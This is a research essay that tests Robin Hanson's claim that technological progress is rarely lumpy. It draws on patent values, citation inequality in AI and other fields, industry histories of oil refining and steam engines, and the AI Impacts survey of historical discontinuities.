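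Luck after the invention matters too. Companies seldom go public before showing that at least one product works, yet most of the inequality among those that did appeared later. Among 53 that survived to 1995, including Microsoft, the tail index of the top quarter fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995, which means greater inequality. Their share prices moved almost at random from month to month, and such movements tend to produce a lognormal distribution. Scherer and colleagues found few companies whose early success clearly led to later success. Microsoft was one, because IBM had chosen its operating system for the personal computer and customers then became locked in.

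All this makes profits look lumpier than the underlying technology, which supports Hanson's view. Copying has the opposite effect, because if rivals quickly imitate a great invention, its inventor may earn little from it and it will look small in a dataset of profits. Profit also matters somewhat in its own right to an overwhelming lead, since a project can spend it on growing faster.

Patents also don't correspond one-to-one with inventions, and a large advance split over many patents would look like a series of small ones. Several patents often protect a single drug, which Scherer and colleagues suggest is one reason why the drug data are the least unequal. Another is that the estimates assume the same profit margin for every drug, although blockbusters probably have higher margins.

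Patents can also raise or lower one another's value. Scherer and colleagues simulated patents whose values followed a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.5, then let each value depend partly on its neighbours'. The resulting distribution curved away from a Pareto, much as the real data do. So even though a lognormal fits the data well, the values of the underlying inventions could still have a Pareto tail.

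When inventions depend on one another, it may be impossible to say how much each contributed. Sanditov takes the example of the bicycle from Silverberg and Verspagen. The bicycle boom of the 1890s needed pneumatic tyres and ball bearings, and ball bearings needed precision grinding machines. If removing any one of these would have prevented the boom, nearly all of the boom's value could be credited to each of them, and those amounts would add up to far more than the total.

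Most small improvements never become patents. If the top tenth of patents held 84 percent of the value of all patents, and unpatented improvements were together worth as much as all patented inventions, that top tenth would hold only 42 percent of the combined value. Patent data cannot show how much the unpatented improvements are worth. The data also omit some very large advances, because patent law generally excludes scientific theories and pure mathematics.

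### Share-price estimates and differences between fields

Share prices can also be used to value individual patents. In 2017 Leonid Kogan and colleagues published estimates for American patents based on how the owner's share price moved in the three days starting when each patent was issued. They subtracted the overall market's movement, estimated how much of the remainder was due to the patent, and multiplied this by the company's total market value. Their updated data cover 2.8 million patents issued between 1926 and 2019.

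This method covers only publicly traded companies, and it measures what investors expected on the day. If investors cannot yet tell a future blockbuster from an ordinary patent, the estimates will be more equal than the eventual profits. The estimates also depend heavily on the company's size, since a 0.1 percent rise in share price is worth a hundred times as much at a company a hundred times as large.

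Vigil and Zhang (2022), in *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements*, used these data to compare fields. They presented the results alongside citations and two studies of patent renewals, one by Mark Schankerman using French patents and one by Deng using patents from ten European countries. The table gives the share of value, or of citations, held by the top 10 percent of patents in each field.

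| Field | French renewals, 1969–82 | European renewals, 1980–85 | US share prices, 1926–2019 | US citations, 1976–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 55% | 85% | 57% | 45% |
| Chemicals | 61% | no estimate | 60% | 45% |
| Mechanical | 76% | no estimate | 52% | 35% |
| Electronics | 80–86% | 86% | 60% | 42% |

These figures bear on whether computing is lumpier than other technologies. Hanson proposed testing this for AI with citations to research papers, but patents can also be used. Electronics clearly has the most unequal patent values in the French renewal data, but it is level with pharmaceuticals in the other renewal study and with chemicals by share prices, and it ranks third of four fields by citations. Vigil and Zhang calculated the French shares by fitting a lognormal to two reported points, the values that 5 percent and 1 percent of patents exceed, so those shares depend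 on the assumed curve.

Electronics is an imperfect stand-in for computing. In the share-price and citation columns, it refers to the "electricity" section of the patent classification, which includes semiconductors and telecommunications. Most computing, including machine learning, is in another section. Vigil and Zhang found that the distribution of patent value was much the same in each of the main branches of electrical technology, and changed little between patents issued before and after 2000. This is a mild reason to expect AI patents to be similar, but none of the four columns measures them separately, and even the newest data end before large language models became commercial products.

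A newer method compares the wording of patents. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) gives a patent a high score if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The scores predict future citations and correlate strongly with market value. The paper defines breakthroughs as the patents with the highest scores. This definition helps identify when and where important inventions appeared, but it cannot establish how rare breakthroughs are, because the cut-off determines how many patents count.

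## What citation counts show about research

Hanson suggested using citations to measure how lumpy AI research is, because citations follow much the same pattern in very different fields. In raw counts, the fields look far apart. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that papers with 100 citations were about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. Most of this difference disappears once we divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. By that measure, an aerospace paper with 20 citations (3.5 times the average) ranks above a developmental biology paper with 100 (2.6 times).

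### The common curve

Radicchi and colleagues studied 14 fields, mostly using papers published in 1999. When they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field, all the fields fell close to a single lognormal curve in which the logarithm of citations has a variance of 1.3, or a σ of about 1.14. Estimates of the variance for individual fields ranged from 1.0 in agricultural economics to 1.8 in anaesthesiology. The only computing field, a category of 704 papers on cybernetics, had a variance of 1.3. *Science of science* (Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2018), the review that Hanson quotes, calls the curves for different disciplines essentially indistinguishable.

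On this curve, the top 10 percent of papers receive about 44 percent of the citations, and the top 1 percent receive about 12 percent. The most cited of 10,000 papers typically receives about 0.4 percent. Actual counts fit the curve fairly well. The most cited of 7,399 astronomy papers had 1,028 citations, or 0.6 percent of the total for that field and year, and the most cited of 8,440 mathematics papers had 0.4 percent. More than half of all citations therefore go to papers outside the top tenth, and no single paper accounts for much of the total. Hanson believes the same is true of innovation in general. Financial returns, however, have a much heavier tail.

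The curve is less universal than it first appeared. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the exercise with 184 fields and about 750,000 papers. They measured what share of each field's papers ranked in the top 10 percent of all papers by relative citations. If every field followed the same curve, that share would be about 10 percent everywhere. It was below 9 percent or above 11 percent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in research on paper and wood. Much of the variation came from papers with no citations, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. When those papers were excluded, only 23 of 176 fields deviated that much, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

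Researchers also disagree about the curve's shape. Thelwall, in *Are the discretised lognormal and hooked power law distributions plausible*, found that neither of the two curves in the title passed a strict test of fit in most of 23 subject categories. Fortunato and colleagues think the tail follows a power law. A 2022 review also titled *Science of science* cites two classic studies that estimated its exponent at about 3, which means a tail index of about 2. Hanson's argument hardly depends on which curve is right, because in a Pareto distribution with an index of 2, the most cited of 10,000 papers typically has 0.6 percent of the citations instead of 0.4 percent.

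### Hanson's test

Hanson reasoned that larger advances attract more citations, so a field with unusually large advances should have unusually unequal citations. He thought the data should show this even if advances had been unusually large only in machine learning, and only in the previous five years. He predicted that citations in recent machine learning would not be much more unequal than those in most fields throughout history.

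Nobody seems to have divided each machine learning paper's citations by the average for its year and compared the resulting curve with those of other fields, but several studies come close. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one paper has nearly all of them.

*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calculated yearly Gini coefficients for seven leading AI conferences, using 60,406 papers from 2014 to 2024. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, as researchers in other fields do in journals. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used 7.2 million papers from all of computer science to measure how unequally each year's new citations were spread across papers of all ages. *The skewness of computer science* (2009)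 separated journal papers from conference papers. Outside computing, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared natural science papers that use AI methods with those that do not.

| Papers | Gini coefficient | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One field and year, on the common curve | 0.58 | implied by a variance of 1.3 |
| Natural science without AI methods | 0.69 | Hao and colleagues |
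| Natural science with AI methods | 0.75 | Hao and colleagues |
| Computer science journals | 0.73 | *The skewness of computer science* |
| Computer science conferences | 0.88 | *The skewness of computer science* |
| All computer science, before the rise that began in 2017 | 0.60 | Lu and colleagues |
| All computer science, at its later peak | 0.69 | Lu and colleagues |
| Seven AI conferences | 0.6–0.8 | Ma and colleagues |

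AI conferences look more unequal than the common curve, and NeurIPS, one of the two main machine learning conferences among the seven, is often near the top of the range. If citations are lognormal, a Gini coefficient of 0.8 means that the top 10 percent of papers have about 70 percent of the citations. Single journals are probably the closest comparison, and almost the whole range for AI conferences is above the usual range for journals. In *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, Golosovsky (2020) reports that lognormal curves for journals usually have a σ between 1 and 1.2, which implies a Gini coefficient between 0.52 and 0.60.

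But the coefficients depend heavily on how each study counts. If half of a field's papers have no citations and the other half follow the common curve, the Gini coefficient is 0.79 instead of 0.58. Uncited papers may account for much of the 0.88 for computer science conferences, a figure that also predates the deep learning boom. Pooling papers from different fields raises the coefficient too, which may be why even natural science without AI reaches 0.69. Compared with 0.69, the coefficients for AI conferences look fairly ordinary.

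Measuring inequality over time with the same method avoids some of these problems. Lu and colleagues found that citation inequality in computer science was flat until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It then rose from 0.60 to 0.69 before falling slightly. If citations are lognormally distributed, this would raise the top tenth's share from about 46 to 56 percent. Growth in the number of papers and citations is unlikely to explain the rise, since it tends to lower measured inequality.

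The rise may be weak evidence about inequality within AI. AI grew from 40 percent to over 55 percent of computer science papers between 2017 and 2025. If its papers also began to attract far more citations than those in other subfields, inequality across computer science would rise even if it stayed the same within each subfield. Ma and colleagues, who looked only at AI conferences, found no steady increase. Citations at most of the conferences were most equal around 2019 to 2021 and then became more unequal again. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds long tails in every AI subfield, with the least pronounced in web research and information retrieval, but its citation curves cover only AI.

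Machine learning citations are probably somewhat more unequal than is typical, which counts mildly against Hanson's prediction. But they are not nearly unequal enough for one paper to outweigh the rest. Even if citations follow a lognormal distribution with a Gini coefficient of 0.8, the most cited of 10,000 papers typically has only about 2 percent of the total.

The most recent years are of most interest here, but they are also the hardest to test. Waltman and colleagues found that fields differ much more when papers have had three years to collect citations than when they have had ten. A comparison of the newest AI papers with those in other fields could therefore show a large difference that has little to do with the size of the advances.

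### Whether citations measure the size of an advance

The common curve might reflect how people cite rather than how large advances are. Radicchi and colleagues point out that the votes for candidates in proportional elections follow a similar curve, with a variance of about 1.1. If some general feature of popularity produces the curve, machine learning's citations could match it perfectly even if the field's advances were much larger than those in other fields.

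One such feature is that citations attract more citations, as in Sanditov's model of patents. In Golosovsky's model, researchers find some papers directly and others through the reference lists of papers they have already decided to cite. *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023) shows that this kind of feedback can produce a heavy tail even if all authors have equal ability. But it goes too far in calling citation counts meaningless as a measure of scientific value. Its result shows that citations can be unequal even when papers are equally valuable, but gives no reason to think that papers are equally valuable.

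Golosovsky's own results suggest that differences between papers matter a great deal. He fitted his model to physics, mathematics and economics papers published in 1984, giving each paper a "fitness" that is mostly fixed at publication. Fitness had nearly the same lognormal distribution in all three fields, and he concludes that this produces the common curve. Citations snowballed differently across fields, which explained why some fields departed from the curve. This is better for Hanson's argument, but fitness here means a paper's appeal to readers, and a convenient dataset could have more appeal than a deep result that few people can use.

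Publicity seems to affect citations in machine learning too. In a study of over 8,000 papers, Wang (2024) compared those shared by social media influencers with others of the same year, venue and topic. The shared papers' median citation count was two to three times as high, although influencers may simply be good at spotting strong papers. Authors' connections seem to matter less. *Beyond Content* (2025) found that adding authors' positions in the research network to a paper's content cut the error in predicting its citations by 2.4 to 4.8 percent.

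If publicity and snowballing inflate citation inequality equally in every field, a lumpier field should still stand out. But Hanson needs evidence that citation inequality responds to lumpiness at all. Waltman and colleagues suggest that some fields deviate from the common curve because the impact of their papers really does vary more. However, the fields with the most unequal citations tend to have low average counts and many uncited papers (about two-thirds in petroleum engineering), and they are not obviously the ones with the greatest breakthroughs. The test would be much more convincing if someone first showed that fields known for a few huge advances have more unequal citations than fields without them.

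### Citations as ranks

Shortly after publishing his test, Hanson added that it could miss differences between fields if citations depend only on an advance's rank within its field. For example, two fields might each have 1,000 advances, with the best advance twice as important as the second best in one field and a million times as important in the other. If the best advance always gets 500 citations, the second best always gets 400, and so on, the two fields will have identical citation curves. Hanson accepted that this would save the hypothesis that fields vary greatly in lumpiness, but he thought it unlikely and wanted clear evidence of such variation first.

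A weaker version of the idea is quite plausible. Citations probably understate the largest advances, for two reasons. Each later paper can cite an earlier one only once, however much it owes to it, so citation counts cannot keep rising in proportion to importance. Researchers also stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted. Lu and colleagues found that the Transformer paper's share of citations peaked and then fell, even though the leading language models continued to build on its design. Hanson asked for evidence that AI is lumpier than other fields, and this alone doesn't provide it. The patent data show no consistent difference in lumpiness between electronics and other technologies.

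### Ordinary lumpiness and unpublished work

*Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the term, raises the possibility that ordinary lumpiness might be enough for a local takeoff, even if machine learning passed Hanson's test. Much depends on how many advances AI needs. If their sizes follow the common citation curve, the largest of 10,000 advances is a negligible part of the total, while the largest of 100 typically contributes about 9 percent. That could be a useful lead, but it is far from an overwhelming one. Both shares would be much larger if the tail were as heavy as that of financial returns.

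The same page describes a case like the first nuclear bomb, in which small insights achieve almost nothing until the last one completes the set. Citation counts would miss this, because every paper involved could have an ordinary number of citations. A reader of Hanson's post similarly objected that AI might improve itself explosively only after crossing some threshold, in which case ordinary citation counts so far would show only that nobody had crossed it. Hanson replied that people who treat AlphaGo Zero as evidence of lumpiness are claiming that AI has already crossed a relevant threshold. This is a fair answer to those people, but it doesn't address the view that the threshold lies ahead.

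Other readers doubted that published papers include the most important work, since companies have good reasons to keep it secret. Hanson answered that the excitement about machine learning came mainly from published results. His answer was reasonable in 2018, a few months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The leading laboratories have since become much more secretive about how they build their best models, so citation counts now omit much of the research that matters most to the argument. They are especially likely to omit the advances that could put one project far ahead, because publishing an advance helps rivals copy it. To measure those advances, researchers would need the laboratories' own records of how much each change improved a model.

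## Studies of how small improvements add up

Patents and papers leave out most of the adjustments engineers make once a machine or process is in use. To measure their effect, some economists have tracked costs or performance in one industry over decades and divided the gains between the original invention and later improvements.

### Oil refining and rayon

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones suitable for gasoline. He divided the history of each process into an alpha phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase of later improvements. These improvements came from building larger units, adopting advances from other industries and learning to run the plant better.

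Enos estimated the inputs that each of four processes needed to make enough gasoline for 100,000 ton-miles of transport. The table gives his figures, with fuel use converted to an index.

| Process | Labour (hours) | Raw material (thousand gallons) | Fuel (1913 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, new, 1913 | 56.0 | 13.6 | 100 |
| Burton, improved, 1922 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 54 |
| Tube and Tank, new, 1922 | 12.3 | 8.9 | 44 |
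| Tube and Tank, improved, 1938 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 31 |
| Houdry, new, 1938 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Fluid, new, 1942 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 23 |
| Fluid, improved, 1955 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8 |

The labour needed for petroleum cracking fell by a factor of 140 in 42 years. On a logarithmic scale, improvements to the Burton, Tube and Tank and Fluid processes account for about 72 percent of that fall. Two of the three new processes needed slightly more labour at first than the improved version of the process they replaced. The third, Fluid, needed far less, but Enos had no figures for improvements to the Houdry process between 1938 and 1942, so some of that gain may have come from those improvements. New inventions mattered more for fuel, where the Houdry process used about a third as much as its predecessor. Enos concluded that improving the processes (the beta phase) was as significant economically as inventing and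 introducing them (the alpha phase).

His figures start with the first Burton plant, so they omit whatever refiners gained from being able to crack oil into gasoline at all. They also combine all the improvements in each beta phase. Labour in the Burton process fell to a sixth of its original level in nine years, but the figures don't show whether this came from hundreds of small changes or a few large ones.

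Enos's history also shows how quickly rivals caught up. Three inventors separately thought of continuous cracking in 1909, and four major continuous processes reached the market between 1920 and 1922. Eugene Houdry later spent his own fortune developing the first practical process that used a catalyst. Once it had proved useful, a group led by Standard Oil of New Jersey set out to develop an alternative that avoided his patents, and had the Fluid process working within about six years.

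For *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), Hollander had free access to thirty years of detailed cost records from several DuPont rayon plants, and to the people who ran them. He attributed a very high proportion of the gains in efficiency to technical change. Economists cite the study mainly for its finding that, at most of the plants, minor technical changes together cut costs by more than major ones did. This is closer to what Hanson needs than Enos's split, because Hollander sorted the changes themselves by size. But the study covers only one product at one company.

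### The Cornish steam engine

The performance of the steam engines that pumped water out of Cornish mines is unusually well documented. Engineers measured an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot using a bushel of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) traces how duty rose.

In 1772 John Smeaton built an engine of the older Newcomen type with a duty of 9.45 million. Three years earlier, James Watt had patented the separate condenser, which greatly reduced wasted heat. His first pumping engines reached 18 million, and his mature design 26 million. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built an engine that combined Watt's design with high-pressure steam, and other engineers adopted its layout. The best Cornish engines reached 47 million by about 1821 and more than 100 million by 1844.

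The share of this progress that came from Watt's condenser depends heavily on the scale used. The table divides the rise from 9.45 million to 100 million in three ways.

| Step | Share of the rise in duty | Share on a logarithmic scale | Share of the coal saved per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeaton's engine to Watt's first | 9% | 27% | 52% |
| Watt's first to his mature design | 9% | 16% | 18% |
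| Watt's mature design to the best engines of about 1821 | 23% | 25% | 18% |
| The best engines of about 1821 to those of 1844 | 59% | 32% | 12% |

The condenser looks small measured by the rise in duty but very large measured by coal saved, because it came when there was the most coal to save. On the logarithmic scale, it supplied about a quarter of the progress made over some seventy years. That is a substantial share for one invention, but the condenser only doubled the engine's efficiency. Smeaton had nearly doubled the duty of earlier Newcomen engines by building a small model and varying its parts one at a time.

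The progress after 1821 fits Hanson's account best. The engineer William Pole wrote in 1844 that it came from using steam at higher pressure, enlarging the boilers, improving minor parts and preventing heat loss. He said it had been so gradual that it was hard to tell who had made each improvement, or when. Few of these changes would appear in patent data. Cornish engineers held fewer than 2 percent of the 873 British patents for steam engines between 1750 and 1852, although Nuvolari considers theirs the liveliest engineering community of the time.

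Local engineers had reasons to avoid patents. Watt's patent was so broad that he and his partner, Matthew Boulton, could block other people's improvements until it expired in 1800, and they refused to license it to engineers in the district. They also charged the mines a third of the money saved on coal. Mine owners resented this and stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt once the patent expired. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design and performance of each engine, so that everyone could copy the best. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained from better engines across the district.

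Nuvolari credits this sharing with markedly faster progress, though its effect is hard to separate from that of Trevithick's engine, which appeared at almost the same time. Even so, the case fits Hanson's point that a project loses something by isolating itself. Boulton and Watt had a large invention and three decades of legal protection, but the engine improved faster once many people worked on it openly.

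### Famous inventions and national income

An invention can transform its own industry and still add little to a whole economy. Economic historians have estimated how much a technology added by asking how much poorer a country would have been without it.

The best-known estimate is from Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Fogel estimated the cost of moving American railways' 1890 freight by river, canal and wagon instead. He included costs such as the extra stocks merchants would need when canals froze, and considered canals that engineers could have built but never did. He put the difference between this cost and the actual one, called the "social saving", at less than 5 percent of national output, or roughly what the economy gained in a year or two of ordinary growth.

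The method assumes that without railways, people would have shipped the same goods between the same places. This exaggerates the loss, since they would have moved some production closer to customers. But the economic historian Paul David objected in 1969 that the calculation left out gains beyond cheaper freight, such as economies of scale from larger markets. More recently, Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower without railways. In their model, many factories were producing less than would have been efficient, so when cheaper transport led them to expand, the economy gained much more than the saving on freight.

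Even the higher figure measures the loss from removing many inventions at once, including locomotives, iron and steel rails, bridges and signals, rather than the effect of a single advance. The social saving also depends on the alternatives, so the same railways would have had a larger one if canals had been much worse.

Nicholas Crafts used a different method, growth accounting, to measure the effect of steam in Britain. He added the contribution of investment in steam engines, railways and steamships to the contribution of their rising efficiency, weighting each by its importance in the economy. In a 2004 article he found that steam added very little to growth before 1830. Its effect peaked at around 0.4 percentage points a year in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Crafts attributed the delay largely to the slow arrival of high-pressure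 steam, so later improvements mattered greatly here too. Growth accounting has much the same weakness as the social saving, because it leaves out changes that steam made possible elsewhere, such as new kinds of factory.

Earlier work by Crafts and Knick Harley had challenged the traditional picture of the industrial revolution as a sudden burst of invention. According to Nuvolari's summary, they found that economy-wide productivity grew more slowly than historians had thought. This slow growth fits Hanson's view, but they also found that the gains were concentrated in a few modernized sectors, which is a kind of lumpiness.

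### New products and bursts

Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, in *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), looked for the sources of growth in employment records for American private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They could not observe innovations directly, so they built a model in which each kind of innovation produces a different pattern of job changes. Many firms will expand or shrink dramatically if firms mostly grow by taking over rivals' products, but changes in employment will usually be modest if they mostly improve products they already make.

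Very large changes were too rare to fit a model in which firms mainly displaced one another. The three economists concluded that most growth came from improvements to existing products, and that established firms improving their own products mattered more than firms taking over other firms' products. Such improvements can be large, as when a chipmaker doubles the speed of its processor, although people often cite the finding as evidence for the importance of small innovations.

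Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts*, studied the products of French manufacturers from 2010 to 2019, sorted into about 4,500 categories. Some firms added dozens of products in a year, whereas standard theories assume that firms add them one at a time. The number of new products per firm had a tail close to a Pareto distribution, and the fitted distribution implies that 20 percent of firms create 76 percent of new products.

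Berlingieri and colleagues give the example of Laboratoire Science & Nature, a cosmetics company that had made only a handful of products since the late 1980s. In the mid-2010s it developed a way to use mineral-rich seawater in skincare. It soon had several times as many products, and its revenue and workforce grew substantially. They suggest that many bursts begin like this, with one idea that has several commercial uses.

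They also checked whether record-keeping could explain the bursts. The pattern remained when they used broader product categories and when they left out firms that had opened or acquired new plants. Firms that added many products earned about as much from each as firms that added one, which would be unlikely if the new products were just existing ones relabelled.

These results are evidence against the idea that innovation always arrives in small, regular steps, but they are weaker evidence about technical advances. A product counts as new if the firm earned nothing from that category the year before, even if other companies have sold it for decades. A furniture maker that starts selling ordinary chairs, tables and beds would show a burst of new products without inventing anything.

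Gaining and losing products explained over 70 percent of the differences between firms in yearly revenue growth, but had little net effect on the total revenue of all firms. New products added 2.2 percent and discontinued ones removed 2.4 percent, while continuing products added 0.6 percent. The bursts mostly moved revenue from some firms to others, so they are a poor guide to overall progress, but they can quickly change a firm's position relative to its rivals.

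### When small improvements depend on a large one

The industry studies might overstate the importance of small improvements, since nobody could have improved the Fluid process before someone had thought of it. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes macro-inventions (radical new ideas without clear precedent) from micro-inventions (refinements and adaptations of existing techniques). Mokyr accepts that micro-inventions account for most gains in productivity. But he argues that without new macro-inventions they would bring diminishing returns, as engineers used up the improvements that a given design allowed.

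According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the Fluid process was no more profitable in 1942 than the processes already in use, and fifty years of improvements realized its potential. But the paper also holds that none of those improvements equalled the original idea, and that without it there would have been nothing to improve.

As with the bicycle and its ball bearings, there is no single right way to divide the credit. Enos's figures show when the gains arrived, but not how much refiners would have achieved by improving the Burton process for another thirty years.

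Given Mokyr's distinction, the second premise of Hanson's argument, that very large advances have been rare, could mean two things. The first is that few advances have produced a very large gain on arrival. The industry studies support this, since Watt's condenser at first only doubled efficiency and new cracking processes sometimes used more labour than the old ones. A better test is to measure sudden jumps across many performance trends, as AI Impacts has done. The second is that few advances have made very large later gains possible. The industry studies cannot establish this, because they count those later gains as small improvements.

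The first meaning matters more for an overwhelming lead if the later improvements are slow and spread among many people. Standard Oil's group had time to work around Houdry's patents, and Cornish engineers carried on from where Watt had stopped. If an AI project made a fundamental advance and its own systems then made most of the later improvements within a few months, rivals would have much less time to join in. The project might end up far ahead even if the advance was modest at first and each later improvement was small.

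## The AI Impacts survey of sudden jumps in technology

The studies of oil refining, rayon and steam engines cover only a few industries. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers many more, from bridges to superconductors. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo did most of the work and last revised it substantially in 2020. They looked for discontinuities, meaning progress that arrives far earlier than expected from the previous trend. They hoped to use the frequency of past discontinuities as a starting estimate for AI.

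This survey tracks the performance of the best machine, material or structure at a given time, while patent and citation data describe individual inventions. A jump in the survey therefore does not have to come from a single large innovation.

### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from acquaintances and questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and some came from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. The group also offered bounties for strong historical examples, ranging from $50 to $500 each according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*.

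For each suggestion it took up, AI Impacts looked for a metric it could track over time. A new cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, might increase the amount one worker can clean in a day, reduce the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or change the number of injuries. AI Impacts chose among such metrics largely by which data it could find. It left out metrics, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, that would jump for uninteresting reasons.

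They then estimated how fast each metric had been improving before each new data point. They treated progress as either linear (adding the same amount every year) or exponential (growing by the same percentage every year) unless the data clearly followed another curve. They chose the relevant period by judgment and used the average rate between its first and last points. When progress seemed to speed up, they waited for two surprising points in a row before treating the faster rate as the new trend.

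The last step was to convert each advance into years. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and has now reached 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios. If performance has been doubling every 20 years, a machine eight times as good as the last one represents three doublings, or 60 years of progress. The discontinuity is 60 years minus the time since the last machine.

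Because the method subtracts the time that has passed, catching up doesn't count as a jump. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. A researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from a well-formed earlier trend. Columbus's second voyage shows why robustness matters. It was so much faster than his first that it counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but AI Impacts attributes the difference to factors such as his crew's experience, ordinary variation in crossing times, and his having reached America only by accident the first time.

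### The ten large, robust jumps

The researchers studied 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Only ten events produced those 14, because one event can cause a jump in several related trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten.

| Event | Year | Metric | Approximate size in years |
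|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 9,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second working transatlantic cable | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
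| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

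In a slow-moving field, a modest improvement can count as a very large jump. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, so the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser counts as about 9,000 years of progress, although it was only about five times as tall as its predecessor. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and YBa2Cu3O7 raised the record temperature for this from around 30 kelvin to around 90. That counts as 140 years of progress because the record had been rising by only 0.41 kelvin a year.

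In a fast-moving field, a huge improvement can look small when measured in years of progress. If performance doubles every two years, a system a thousand times better than the last one is only about 20 years ahead. To be 100 years ahead, it would have to be about a thousand trillion times better. Much of computing has improved roughly that fast, so a lack of large discontinuities there would be weak evidence that computing advances in small steps.

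Years are still a useful unit for thinking about a lead because they show how long rivals would take to catch up if they kept improving at the old rate and copied nothing. In practice, rivals usually copy the advance or are close to making it themselves.

### How common large jumps were

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or one per trend every thousand years. This is the average of the trends' rates, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. Pooling all the years gives about 0.02 percent, but thousands of early years with poor data pull that figure down.

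Large, robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points. If each new point independently had that chance of being such a jump, there would be about an even chance of at least one among fifty points.

Large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of the total progress in a trend, or 16 percent on a logarithmic scale. This share is the survey's closest thing to a direct measure of lumpiness. It supports Hanson's claim that most progress doesn't come from a few large advances, although the other 86 percent includes progress from the 74 other discontinuities as well as from small steps. Most trends had no large, robust jumps, but in those that had at least one, such jumps accounted for 38 percent of the progress.

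Grace wrote that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". At first, many suggested examples had turned out not to be discontinuous, which she had taken as a sign that few existed. Later suggestions were better, and the researchers also came across jumps where they weren't especially looking. Using a more systematic method, they also found many jumps that don't look remarkable on a graph, and Grace was unsure how much those matter.

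### How a threshold turned steady progress into a jump

Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship, and passenger liners had been getting faster in small steps for about eighty years. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber. They took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the record-holding liner. AI Impacts calculates that liners, improving at their previous rate, would have needed about 350 more years to reach that speed.

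But aeroplanes had not suddenly become four times as fast. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. Grace points out that if the aeroplane could have made the whole crossing at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Even that overstates its lead, because it compares the aeroplane's top speed with the liner's average. At first, though, aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles.

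Aeroplanes gained range and speed gradually. Their speed rose from 30 miles an hour to Alcock and Brown's 122 in sixteen years, or about 6 miles an hour each year. None of this affected the transatlantic speed record until an aeroplane could cross the ocean, and then the record jumped by all sixteen years of improvement at once.

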